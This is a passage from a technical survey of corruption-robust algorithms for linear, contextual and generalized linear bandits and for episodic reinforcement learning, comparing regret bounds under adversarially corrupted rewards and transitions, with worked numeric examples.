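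Each play in an uncertain direction enlarges V in that direction, which limits the sum of the squared uncertainties u² over all rounds to about 2d ln(1 + T/λ). By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of u is at most √(2dT ln(1 + T/λ)). Multiplying by 2β gives regret of order d√T, up to logarithms.

### Why a larger radius is not enough

If the adversary adds cᵢ to the reward in round i, the estimate θ̂ shifts by V⁻¹Σcᵢxᵢ. In the norm that defines the ellipsoid, this shift is at most Σ|cᵢ|u(xᵢ), which is at most C/√λ because u never exceeds 1/√λ. A learner that knows C can add C/√λ to the radius so that the ellipsoid contains θ again. But the radius multiplies the sum of uncertainties over all rounds, so the regret grows by a term of order C√(dT).

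For unrelated arms, this allowance is much larger than necessary. After n plays of an arm, the widened ellipsoid allows for an error of about C/√n, while a widened interval for that arm alone allows for C/n. With C = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the allowances are about 10 and 0.1. The ellipsoid has only one radius, so making it large enough to cover corruption in the least explored direction also increases the allowance in every other direction.

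Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is more than a weakness of the proof. Their example has one feature, with coefficient 1, and noiseless rewards. For the first 100 rounds, the learner chooses between the arms +1 and −1, and the adversary reverses the sign of every reward, which changes each reward by 2, for a total corruption of 200. Afterwards the rewards are clean, but the only arms are +0.01 and −0.01.

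The learner's estimate of the coefficient is now negative. Each clean observation counts for only 0.01² = 0.0001 in the regression, so it takes a million of them to outweigh the first hundred. A larger radius does not help, because the two arms always have the same uncertainty and so get the same bonus. Over a million rounds, the regret is about 20,200, or 100 times the corruption. By scaling the second pair of arms to suit C and T, Wei and colleagues obtain regret of order √(CT) for any symmetric ellipsoid around θ̂, however wide.

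*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives a lower bound of order min{C√T, T} on the regret of a learner that makes no allowance for corruption. The regret can exceed this bound. When the arms are unrelated, OFUL is a form of UCB, and corruption of order log T is enough to make UCB's regret linear in T.

This is hard to reconcile with a remark in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) that LinUCB, which is essentially the same algorithm as OFUL, keeps sublinear regret under any corruption that grows more slowly than √T. The remark seems to hold only if LinUCB widens its ellipsoid to allow for the corruption.

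### Weighting observations by their uncertainty

He and colleagues remove the product of C and √T by changing the regression. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL (confidence-weighted OFUL), gives the observation in each round the weight

w = min( 1, α/u(x) ),

where u(x) is the arm's uncertainty just before the play and α is a small constant. The weighted regression uses

V = λI + Σ wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ wᵢrᵢxᵢ.

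The learner then chooses arms as in OFUL. The weight doesn't depend on the reward, so an adversary that sees the chosen arm cannot increase the weight of the reward it is about to corrupt.

In the ellipsoid's units, the corruption now shifts the estimate by at most Σ|cᵢ|wᵢu(xᵢ). By the choice of weight, wᵢu(xᵢ) was at most α in round i, and it can only shrink afterwards because more data never increases the uncertainty. The total shift is therefore at most

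α Σ|cᵢ| ≤ αC.

When α is of order √d/C, this is of order √d, about the same as the allowance for sampling noise. The learner does not need to identify which rewards are corrupted.

For example, take two features, λ = 1 and C = 100, so α = √2/100 ≈ 0.014. Suppose the learner has played the arm (1,0) so often that its entry in V is 10,000, and has never played (0,1), whose entry is still 1. The uncertainties are 0.01 and 1, so a new observation of (1,0) gets full weight and a new observation of (0,1) gets a weight of 0.014.

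The learner now tries (0,1), whose true reward is 0, but the adversary changes the observed reward to 1. Ordinary ridge regression would raise the arm's estimated reward from 0 to 0.5. With the weight, the estimate rises to only 0.014. The same false reward on the well-explored arm would shift its estimate by only 0.0001, even at full weight.

Uncorrupted observations of (0,1) get the same small weight, so the learner explores new directions more slowly. Raising the arm's entry in V from 1 to 2 takes about 59 plays instead of one. The weight rises as data accumulates and reaches 1 after about 9,900 plays.

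During this phase, the uncertainty after n plays is roughly 2/(αn). Multiplying it by a radius of order √d gives a confidence width of order C/n, ignoring logarithms. Weighting therefore recovers the C/n allowance for corruption in the widened interval for a single arm, without requiring the learner to play any arm repeatedly.

### From weights to regret

The regret is still at most the sum of 2βu(x), where β is now of order √d + αC, up to logarithmic factors. He et al. split this sum by weight.

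Rounds with full weight contribute at most order β√(dT), as in the clean case. In the other rounds, w = α/u(x), so u(x) = w·u(x)²/α. The potential argument limits the weighted sum of u² to order d, so these rounds contribute order βd/α. Together,

regret ≲ (√d + αC)·√(dT) + (√d + αC)·d/α.

The value of α must be small enough to limit corruption in the estimate but large enough to avoid discarding too much genuine data. With α = √d/C, the first term is of order d√T and the second is of order dC. The bound holds with high probability, even if the available arms change arbitrarily from round to round.

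Neither term in the regret bound can be much smaller. On clean data, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order d√T. The lower bound of order KC for strong corruption used K unrelated arms, and a d-dimensional linear bandit can include d such arms, so the bound becomes order dC here.

The next table shows the bounds with their constants for five features, a million rounds and δ = 0.01. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, a coefficient vector of length at most 1, and α and λ as in He and colleagues' theorem.

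| Budget C | Bound with widened ellipsoid | Bound with weighted regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135,000 | 135,000 |
| 10 | 628,000 | 189,000 |
| 100 | more than a million | 309,000 |
| 1,000 | more than a million | more than a million |

Weighting makes a large difference, but the guarantees are weak at this horizon and become useful only over longer runs. At a billion rounds, the weighted bound for C = 1,000 is about 9.6 million, or about 1% of the number of rounds.

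The actual regret can be much lower. In the one-feature example with α = 1/200 and λ = 1, the 100 reversed rewards get a total weight of about 0.56 instead of 100. The learner needs about 8,300 clean rounds instead of a million to correct its estimate, and its regret falls from 20,200 to about 366.

He and colleagues also give a bound of order d²/Δ + dC, where Δ is the smallest positive gap in any round. If 2βu(x) is below Δ, the learner must have chosen a best arm, so only rounds with larger uncertainty can add to the regret. This bound is less useful when the arms change, because a single round with two nearly equal arms can make Δ tiny.

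If the linear model is wrong by up to ε in every round, the learner can treat the errors as corruption with C = εT. CW-OFUL then has regret of order d√T + dεT, whereas methods designed for such errors reduce the second term to √d·εT. He et al. leave open whether one algorithm can achieve the best bound for both corruption and model error.

### Earlier ways to limit the corruption

Earlier bandit algorithms had already used weighted regression, giving less weight to noisy observations or, when the environment changes, to old ones. Research on corrupted linear bandits had mostly focused on controlling which arms the learner plays.

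| Work | Arms | Corruption | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2019) | Fixed, finite set | Weak | d^2.5·C/Δ + d⁶/Δ² |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | Fixed, finite set | Strong | √(dT log K) + d^1.5·C |
| Zhao and colleagues (2021) | Changing | Weak | d√T + dC√T |
| He and colleagues | Changing | Strong | d√T + dC |

The last three bounds require the learner to know C. In 2019, Li and colleagues extended the ideas behind BARBAR to linear rewards, but in their bound C is still divided by the gap, and the second term grows with d⁶.

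Bogunovic and colleagues made the corruption term additive by using an optimal design, which is a choice of arms and of how often to play each. After a phase of m rounds, the design keeps the uncertainty of every remaining arm at or below order √(d/m). Corruption can then shift any arm's estimated reward by at most C·√(d/m)·√(d/m) = Cd/m. Over a next phase of 2m rounds, this adds order dC to the regret, whatever m is. (This calculation is a factor of √d better than the bound they proved.)

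The design requires the learner to return to the same arms many times, which is impossible if each visitor brings a new set. Bogunovic and colleagues therefore treat changing arms separately, assuming diverse features. Even if the learner always plays the arm that looks best, the features of the arms it plays must vary by at least λ₀ in every direction. The learner then gathers enough data in every direction for ordinary regression, and a greedy learner has regret of order (√(dT) + C)/λ₀ without exploring on purpose or knowing C. The guarantee is weak if some feature rarely varies among the arms that look best.

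*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao et al., 2021) drops the diversity assumption, but its regret bound multiplies C by √T. When the budget is unknown, the regret is of order dC²√T. CW-OFUL avoids multiplying C by √T when the budget is known. For an unknown strong budget, He and colleagues set the algorithm's guess of the budget to √T, because no algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data can tolerate much more corruption than that.

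The same ideas carry over to Gaussian-process bandits, where the learner maximizes an unknown smooth function instead of a linear one. The maximum information gain γ, a measure of how much T noisy observations can reveal about the function, replaces d. An earlier method with widened confidence bounds had regret of order C√(Tγ), and its designers asked whether C had to multiply a term that grows with √T. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that reduces the corruption term to Cγ^1.5 when the budget is known and the adversary sees the chosen point. The algorithm switches points rarely, plays each one many times and averages its rewards, so the adversary has to falsify many observations to shift one average. The new term is much smaller for very smooth functions, where γ grows only with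 powers of log T, but for rougher functions γ can grow with a power of T. In simulations of a robot pushing an object, the two most effective attacks severely reduced the performance of GP-UCB, the standard algorithm, but had little effect on the new one.

### An unknown budget under weak corruption

Under weak corruption, random choices can again protect a learner that doesn't know C. In the bounds below, C∞ is the weak budget, the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward.

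Wei and colleagues run several copies of an algorithm, each with a different assumed budget, under a model-selection procedure called COBE. With VOFUL, a variant of OFUL that clips the data in its confidence set, the regret is of order

d^4.5·√T + d⁴·C∞.

This bound has the right dependence on T and C∞, and it holds even when the available arms change arbitrarily. But the algorithm must search a confidence set formed by exponentially many constraints, so it is too slow for practical use.

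The faster version runs copies of OFUL modified to allow for the assumed corruption. Its regret, ignoring factors of d, is of order √T + √(T·Σc²), where c is the largest change in each round. The second term depends on how the adversary spreads its budget. Over a million rounds, a budget of 100 contributes about 100 if the adversary spreads it evenly, but 10,000 if it uses one unit in each of 100 rounds.

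Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2022), in *Contexts can be Cheap*, take a different approach that assumes the sets of arms are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They turn the contextual problem into one with a fixed set of arms. For every possible coefficient vector θ′, they define

g(θ′) = the average, over random sets of arms, of the arm that would be best if θ′ were true.

The learner treats each g(θ′) as an arm. When its algorithm chooses g(θ′), the learner plays whichever available arm is best under θ′. The expected reward is exactly ⟨g(θ′),θ⟩, so the new problem is also linear, with the same unknown θ.

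Suppose that half of the rounds offer the arms (1,0) and (0,1), and the other half offer only (0.5,0.5). A learner that prefers the first feature plays (1,0) when it can, so its average arm is (0.75,0.25). A learner that prefers the second feature has an average arm of (0.25,0.75). This turns the changing sets into a fixed problem with two arms. If the true coefficients are 0.7 and 0.5, the mean rewards of these arms are 0.65 and 0.55.

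If the distribution is unknown, the learner estimates g from the sets it has seen so far. Using this estimate makes the fixed problem slightly nonlinear, so the learner needs an algorithm that tolerates small errors in the linear model. Hanna and colleagues use one that is also robust to corruption and obtain regret of order d√T + d^1.5·C∞ with high probability, without knowing C∞.

They call this the first algorithm with such a bound for changing arms and an unknown budget. But earlier in 2022, He and colleagues pointed out that COBE can also run copies of CW-OFUL, which gives a bound of d√T + dC∞ and needs no assumption about how the arms change. With ten features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the factor multiplying C∞ is 10,000 for COBE with VOFUL, 32 for the reduction and 10 for COBE with CW-OFUL. With the reduction, however, any better algorithm for fixed arms immediately improves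 the contextual bound.

Such an improvement came in 2024. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, credit a paper by Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied SAMBA) with regret of order

d√T + min( dC, √d·C∞ )

for fixed coefficients, together with matching lower bounds. Strong corruption can thus increase the corruption term by a factor of √d for the same budget. For unrelated arms the factor was K, because BARBAT and similar methods had reduced the weak term to C. A general linear bandit can have many more arms than features, and even a weak adversary can then force regret of order √d·C∞.

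Wang, Li and colleagues study a learner with a limited supply of a resource, such as an advertising budget. The learner may have many features, but only a few matter for each arm. Their weak adversary falsifies both the rewards and the recorded use of the resource. An expensive advertisement that the system repeatedly records as cheap can look attractive while spending still appears to be within budget.

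If the learner knows a valid upper bound Γ on the total corruption, its regret with forced exploration is of order T^(2/3) + Γ·T^(1/3). Without forced exploration, the regret is of order √T + Γ, but this additive dependence on Γ assumes that the rounds in which the learner plays each arm will be informative enough. If no upper bound on the corruption is available, both regret bounds gain a term for comparing different guesses of Γ.

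### Clicks and other nonlinear rewards

A linear model can predict a click probability below 0 or above 1. Generalized linear models avoid this by passing ⟨x,θ⟩ through a fixed curve, such as the S-shaped logistic curve for clicks. The curve's slope determines how much an observation reveals about θ. Where the curve is nearly flat, a large change in ⟨x,θ⟩ barely changes the click probability.

*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* adapts He and colleagues' weights to generalized linear models by including the slope in the matrix that measures uncertainty. The learner knows C, and the adversary sees the chosen arm and its reward before altering the reward. After each play, the learner also finds out how noisy the observation was, for example from the number of page views behind a reported click rate.

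The algorithm limits the weight of any observation in a poorly explored direction, even if its noise is low. An adversary can falsify a click rate based on a million views as easily as one based on ten, and giving the more precise rate more weight would increase the damage.

If all observations have the same noise parameter, regret is of order

d√(Σ s(t)) + dκC + d²κ,

where s(t) is the slope at the best arm in round t, and κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope that the model allows. With logistic rewards, the slope at click probability p is p(1 − p). If the best advertisement always has a click rate of 1%, the first term is about a tenth of d√T. But κ is then at least 101, so the corruption term is at least 101 times the dC of the linear model. The known lower bound is only of order dC, and it is open whether the factor κ is necessary.

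### Coefficients that change

In the linear bandits discussed so far, θ is the same in every round. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* lets one adversary choose a new coefficient vector in each round, based on the history, while a second adversary corrupts the reward after seeing the chosen arm and its clean reward. The learner knows C, T and the set of arms, which is fixed. Regret is measured against the best single arm, using the clean rewards.

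The second adversary's changes can't simply count as part of the changing coefficients, because they depend on which arm the learner has drawn and need not be linear in the features. The usual estimates for changing coefficients also divide each reward by the probability of drawing that arm, so a strong adversary can exploit them in the same way as it can exploit Tsallis-INF's estimates.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* replaces these probabilities with a radius for each arm that limits how much any single observation can change its estimate. The radii never shrink, and the regularizer includes a matching bonus that cancels the remaining error. With K arms, regret is of order

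√(dT log K) + dC,

up to further logarithms. The same approach gives d√T + dC for infinite sets of arms, compared with d^1.5·√T + dC in earlier work, so changing coefficients do not worsen the rate. But for infinite sets the algorithm has to work with a grid whose size is exponential in d, and no fast algorithm with this rate is known.

### Contexts that depend on the past

The reduction of Hanna and colleagues requires each set of arms to be independent of earlier sets. This independence often fails in practice. For example, a robot's options depend on where it was a moment ago. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) allows the sets to follow a Markov chain, in which the next set depends on the current one but not on the learner's choices.

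Their solution is to delay the feedback. The algorithm for fixed arms receives each reward only after about log T/(1 − b) rounds, where b, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the chain's dependence on its past fades. The delay makes the current set of arms nearly independent of the data the learner uses to make its decision. With b = 0.9 and a million rounds, the delay is about 140 rounds.

If the learner does not know the chain's long-run distribution, it estimates g in phases, and its regret is of order d√(T log T/(1 − b)). These theorems assume uncorrupted rewards. Buyukkalayci and colleagues name adversarial corruption as an extension, in which the learner would use a corruption-robust algorithm for the fixed arms. That algorithm would presumably determine what the learner has to know and which adversary it can withstand.

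### Regularization methods and the shape of the arm set

Like Tsallis-INF, some algorithms for linear bandits use a regularizer and work without knowing C or whether the rewards are stochastic. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) studies such methods under a restricted form of weak corruption. In each round, the adversary adds a vector to θ before the learner draws its arm, so the altered rewards are still linear in the features. C is the sum over rounds of the largest resulting change to any arm's reward. The bounds are for observed-reward regret.

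Earlier algorithms of this kind were already known, by the self-bounding argument, to have regret of order d log T/Δ + √(C·d log T/Δ), ignoring some logarithms, where Δ is the smallest gap. On clean data, the first term can be far larger than necessary. Suppose two arms are nearly tied, but playing a third, poor arm gives a lot of information about θ. A few plays of the third arm may be enough to identify the better of the two with little regret. The information-acquisition complexity c* measures the lowest regret at which a learner can gather enough information to tell the best arm from the others, and it can stay bounded while 1/Δ grows without limit.

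For a finite set of arms, Zhao and Tan's algorithm has regret of order

c*·log K·log T + √(C·d log K)/Δ^(129/256),

plus a term that depends on neither T nor C. They had hoped to replace the gap in the corruption term with c* too, but proved that this is impossible in general. Even when c* is bounded, the adversary can force regret of order √(C/Δ), or √T if that is smaller.

An informative arm therefore makes learning from clean data easier, but it doesn't protect the learner in the same way against corruption, because an adversary still needs little corruption to hide a small gap. The exponent is 129/256 in the upper bound and 1/2 in the lower bound. At a gap of 0.01, the bounds differ by only about 2%, apart from the factors that depend on d and K.

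With infinitely many arms, the shape of the set also matters. Zhao and Tan call a problem sharp if an arm's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best arm, as it is at the corner of a polygon. Near the best arm on a smooth, curved edge, the gap can be proportional only to the square of that distance, so a slight corruption of θ moves the best arm along the edge.

On sharp problems, their second algorithm has a corruption term of order √C·log C, with a factor that depends on the problem. Without sharpness, such a guarantee is impossible in general. Zhao and Tan construct a two-feature problem where every algorithm must incur regret of order C^(2/3) when the corruption budget C is of order √T.

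## Reinforcement learning with corrupted episodes

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, a choice affects the situation the learner faces next as well as the current reward. The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), in which the learner plays T episodes of H steps each. At every step it observes one of S states, picks one of A actions, receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to the next state. The mean reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

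A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state and step. Let V_h(x) be the highest expected reward that the learner can still collect from state x at step h, and Q_h(x,a) the same total if it takes action a first. Then

Q_h(x,a) = r(x,a) + Σ p(x′|x,a)·V_{h+1}(x′), V_h(x) = maxₐ Q_h(x,a),

where r is the mean reward, p gives the transition probabilities, and the sum runs over the possible next states x′. A learner that knew r and p could compute these values backward from the last step. Clean regret adds up, over the episodes, how much worse the learner's policy is than the best one in the uncorrupted MDP.

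### False rewards and false transitions

An adversary can corrupt the rewards, the transitions or both. If it corrupts only the rewards, much of the bandit theory still applies, because a given policy reaches each state with the same probability in every episode. The learner can therefore divide an observed loss by the probability of reaching that state and action, just as Tsallis-INF divides an arm's observed loss by the probability of choosing that arm. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* is one of several works on arbitrary losses with fixed transitions, where regret of order √T is possible.

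The self-bounding argument also applies to reinforcement learning. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves regret of order U + √(UC), up to a smaller term, where U is of order H²S²A·log²T/Δ and Δ is the smallest gap. This bound assumes that the learner sees the losses of all states and actions after each episode. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) proves a bound of the same form for a learner that sees only the total loss of each episode.

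False transitions do more damage than false rewards. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and the first action leads to a branch that gives a reward of 1 at each of the other nine. A false reward at the first step changes the estimated value of this action by at most 1/n after n tries. If the adversary instead diverts the learner once to a branch that gives no reward, the estimate can fall by 9/n. The learner also spends the rest of that episode in the wrong branch and collects no data about the good one. Because the learner computes values backward, a false transition at step 8 also distorts the estimates for every earlier step that can lead there.

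Dividing by the probability of reaching a state no longer works either, since the adversary can change that probability from one episode to the next. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* handles corrupted rewards but leaves corrupted transitions to future work.

### Optimism with supervision

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues were the first to allow corrupted transitions when the learner sees only the outcomes of its own actions. The corruption is weak, and C is the number of corrupted episodes. In such an episode, the adversary may replace all the rewards and transitions.

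If the learner knows C, it can adapt UCBVI, a standard algorithm that extends UCB to MDPs. UCBVI estimates r and p from all past data, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated Q-value and plays the action with the highest result. To allow for corruption, the learner adds CH²/N to the bonus, where N is the number of times it has taken this action in this state. One factor of H is there because a corrupted episode can include up to H such visits, and the other because each visit can distort the value by up to H. The allowance again shrinks as 1/N, so it adds only about C·log T per state and action to the regret, apart from factors of H. The total is of order

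min( √(SAT), G ) + S²A + SA·C,

ignoring logarithms and factors of H. G is a measure of difficulty that grows as the gaps between actions shrink.

When C is unknown, running elimination in layers is not enough, because elimination on its own is too slow in an MDP even without corruption. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues prove this with a combination lock. In each state, one action leads to the next state and every other action leads to a dead end, and only the full sequence of H correct actions gives a reward. A learner that chooses uniformly at random among the actions it has not ruled out finds the sequence with probability 1/A^H per episode. With two actions and 20 steps, that is about once in a million episodes, and the regret is at least T/8 for any T up to about 262,000. Optimism solves the lock much faster, because the bonus of an unexplored state raises the value of the actions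 that lead to it.

The SUPERVISED.C algorithm runs an optimistic learner in each of about log₂ T layers. For every state and step, each layer gives the next faster layer a list of the actions that could still be best. The faster layer plays the most promising action on that list. The layers rebuild these lists in every episode, so no action is permanently eliminated.

In a bandit, every layer can try every arm, but in reinforcement learning a slow layer may never visit the states where a fast layer is making mistakes. Each episode therefore starts in the fastest layer and may switch to a slower one at any step, with a probability that roughly halves for each successively slower layer. The slow layer then continues from a state that the fast layer's policy has reached. The episode's data go to the layer that was active at the end.

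Each layer ℓ also computes a second bound from the data of all episodes, with an allowance of 2^ℓ·H²/N, and uses the tighter of the two bounds. Without this second bound, the slow layers would take too long to rule out poor actions.

The regret is of order

C·min( √(SAT), G ) + S²A·C + SA·C²,

ignoring logarithms and factors of H. As in the bandit version, the factor C in the first term comes from waiting for a layer slow enough to be reliable. The C² term arises because the same factor also multiplies the allowance for corruption in the shared data. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the bound is useful only while C is below about √T.

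### Policies as arms

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, removed the product of C and √T by building on BARBAR, which never discards an arm but plays poor ones less often. In their version, BARBAR-RL, each policy is an arm. They also measure corruption more finely, using C^r to add up the largest change to any mean reward at each step and C^p to do the same for the transition probabilities.

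With ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰, too many for the learner to try each one. It groups policies with similar estimated gaps and evaluates each group from shared data. For every state and action, it stores the rewards and next states it has observed. To simulate a policy, it starts in the first state, takes an unused record for the policy's action, moves to the next state in that record, and repeats. If the records for some state and action run out too often, the learner plays the policy for real to collect more. Each refill roughly doubles the supply, so at an accuracy of 0.1 the learner needs to play only about 300 of the 10³⁰ policies.

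False transitions can keep this procedure from finishing, because the real plays then do not supply the records the simulations need, so the learner restarts it whenever it takes too long. A failed attempt of N episodes implies transition corruption of at least order √N, so the failed attempts together last at most about (C^p)² episodes.

Under weak corruption, the regret of BARBAR-RL is of order

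min( √T, 1/Δ ) + C^r + C^p + C^p·(C^p + C^r),

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best policy and a worse one, and factors of S, A and H are left out. If the adversary corrupts only rewards, the bound is linear in the corruption. Chen and colleagues conclude that false transitions affect regret much more than false rewards do, although this is a comparison of upper bounds for one algorithm.

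For strong corruption, the algorithm permanently eliminates policies, using confidence intervals wide enough to tolerate total corruption of order √T. Its regret is of order √T + (C^r + C^p)². As in bandits, the quadratic term is unavoidable for any algorithm whose regret on clean data is of order √T, although the quadratic term in the bound for weak corruption turned out to be avoidable.

Both algorithms are impractical because they have to simulate every policy. For ten states and ten steps, that already means about 10³⁰ simulations.

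### COBE: testing whether a guess is too small

Wei and colleagues obtained regret of order √T + C with an efficient algorithm and without knowing C. Their method, COBE, runs several copies of any algorithm that works for a known budget, using different guesses of the budget. They scale rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1. They define the corruption in an episode as H times the largest error that false rewards and transitions can together cause in a one-step value calculation.

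1. Set the smallest guess, 2^k, to order √T. Start one copy for each of the guesses 2^k, 2^(k+1), 2^(k+2) and so on.
2. In each episode, draw a copy at random. The copy with guess 2^i has probability αᵢ = 2^(k−i−1) for i > k, and the copy with the smallest guess gets the rest, which is at least one half.
3. Play the policy of the copy drawn, and give the data to that copy only.
4. Divide the total reward Rᵢ that each copy has earned by αᵢ. This estimates what the copy would have earned if it had run in every episode.
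5. Compare every copy i with every copy j that has a larger guess. Stop if

Rᵢ/αᵢ + Bᵢ/αᵢ < Rⱼ/αⱼ − (allowance for chance and corruption),

where Bᵢ is the most regret that copy i should have had if its guess was large enough.

6. After a stop, discard the smallest guess, increase k by 1 and start again with new copies.

If C is at most 2^k, the smallest guess, then every guess is large enough and each copy's regret stays within its limit. No copy can earn much more than the best policy would, so the inequality in step 5 holds only with small probability. Stopping is therefore evidence that the smallest guess was too low.

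A wrong guess may also go undetected, but then it does little harm. At least one copy has a large enough guess and earns nearly as much reward as the best policy. If the test does not stop the run, the copies with smaller guesses cannot earn much less than that copy. The test only checks whether a copy earns too little, so it does not need to identify which episodes the adversary corrupted.

The allowances are large. For a copy with probability 1/4, the part that covers chance variation is 8√(4t·ln(T/δ)) after t episodes. With a million episodes in total and δ = 0.01, this is about 6,900 after 10,000 episodes and 68,700 at the end, so even then the test cannot detect a difference in average reward below 0.069 per episode.

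COBE requires the adversary to fix its corruption before the learner draws a copy. Suppose the smallest guess is 1,024. The copy with a guess of 32,768 runs in only 1/64 of the episodes, so it should receive at most about 512 units of corruption. Wei and colleagues set its allowance to 640 plus a term that grows only with log T. An adversary that could see which copy was running would concentrate all its corruption in that copy's episodes, and the allowance would be far too small.

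With the widened UCBVI as the base algorithm, the regret is of order √(SAT) + S²A + SA·C, again ignoring logarithms and factors of H. Its dependence on T and C matches a lower bound that Wei and colleagues credit to Wu et al. (2021). The method needs little computation because only one copy has to plan in each episode.

An extended version, G-COBE, replaces √T with min(√T, 1/Δ), where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. It first identifies a candidate for the best policy, then plays it in most episodes while checking it against an algorithm that may use any other policy. In an MDP, Δ can be tiny. If two actions differ by 0.2 in a state that the best policy reaches in one episode out of a thousand, Δ is at most 0.0002, and 1/Δ is larger than √T for a million episodes. If the best policy never reaches some state, the action there does not affect the total reward, so two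 policies tie for best and Δ is 0. The improvement therefore applies to few MDPs. Getting the smaller quantity G together with a corruption term of order C is an open problem.

The table compares the bounds for a million episodes when the gaps are too small to improve them. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors of S, A and H, and assumes that all the corruption is in the transitions. C is also defined slightly differently in each work, so only large differences between the bounds matter.

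| Algorithm | Order of clean regret | C = 100 | C = 10,000 | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI with known C | √T + C | 1,100 | 11,000 | Low |
| SUPERVISED.C | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | No guarantee | About log T times as high |
| BARBAR-RL | √T + C² | 11,000 | No guarantee | Grows with the number of policies |
| COBE with UCBVI | √T + C | 1,100 | 11,000 | Low |

The case for these designs is theoretical. None of the three papers reports simulations in its main text, and the constants in COBE's test are so large that the designs could rank differently in practice.

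### Too many states to count

Bounds that grow with S are useless for a robot with a camera, which hardly ever sees the same image twice. Such a learner has to estimate values with a class of functions, such as linear functions or neural networks. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) extended the weighted regression of CW-OFUL to such classes. The weight is still min(1, α/u), but the uncertainty u needs a new definition because a general class has no matrix V.

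Let f̂ be the function that currently fits the data best. For a new pair z of state and action, they define

u(z) = max | f(z) − f̂(z) | / √( λ + Σ wₛ·( f(zₛ) − f̂(zₛ) )² ),

where the maximum is over all functions f that are still plausible, and the sum is over past observations zₛ with weights wₛ. The uncertainty is high if some function agrees with f̂ on the past data but makes a very different prediction for z.

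In an MDP, the learner fits these functions backward from the last step. The target at each step is the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so the regression has to tolerate false transitions as well as false rewards. For a known C, the regret is of order

√( TH·D·ln N ) + C·D,

where ln N measures the size of the function class and D is the sum of its eluder dimensions over the H steps. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each one is still unpredictable from those before it. For functions that are linear in d features it is about d, and for quadratic functions about d². In a linear MDP, the bound becomes d^1.5·H√T + dH·C.

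This was the first bound for general function classes in MDPs that adds C instead of multiplying it by a power of T. Like CW-OFUL, the method covers strong corruption, and a learner that does not know C can guess that C is √T or, under weak corruption, use COBE. In a linear MDP, combining the method with COBE gives a corruption term of dH·C, down from d⁴H·C for an earlier and much slower algorithm.

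Ye and colleagues call their general method efficient if the learner can solve the weighted regression efficiently, but the uncertainty of each new observation depends on all the past data. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* points out that the computation per round therefore grows with the number of rounds, even in the one-step case. For generalized linear rewards, the corruption term of the general method is dκ²C, where κ is again 1 divided by the smallest slope. This is κ times the corruption term of the method designed for such rewards.

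### When every episode is corrupted

If the adversary changes the transitions in every episode, C is proportional to T and all of these bounds are linear in T. The learner then cannot guarantee sublinear clean regret, because the data may contain no information about the uncorrupted MDP. It can still try to match the best fixed policy on the episodes as they occur, which corresponds to observed-reward regret.

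Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) show in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that this is possible but very slow, and that the best fixed policy may need memory. In their example, two sets of transitions alternate over five episodes. An early state reveals which set is in force, and the set determines the right action in a later state. A policy that uses only the current state has an average loss of 2/5, while one that also uses the earlier state has zero loss.

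The example also shows why it does not help to estimate average transition probabilities, as earlier methods did. Averaging removes the link between the early state and the later one, so in the averaged MDP there is nothing worth remembering. The algorithm of Wang, Ji and colleagues, AD-FTRL, does not estimate transitions at all. It uses importance weighting to estimate how often a policy would produce each complete sequence of states and actions. The adversary has to choose all losses and transitions in advance, and the regret is of order

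√( (SA)^H · T ),

which matches their lower bound up to logarithms. With ten states, two actions and three steps, this is about 89,000 for a million episodes. With ten steps, the bound falls below T only after about 10 trillion episodes.

Many systems are vulnerable at only a few points, such as one router in a network. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, let the adversary control the transitions at m fixed steps of every episode, while the others stay the same. Under the usual definition of C, even one such step can make C proportional to T. Their regret bound is exponential only in m. If the vulnerable steps are consecutive, it is of order

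H·√( (SA)^(m+1) · T ),

even compared with policies that have a memory. For ten states, two actions, ten steps and one vulnerable step, this is about 200,000 for a million episodes, or 2% of the largest possible loss.

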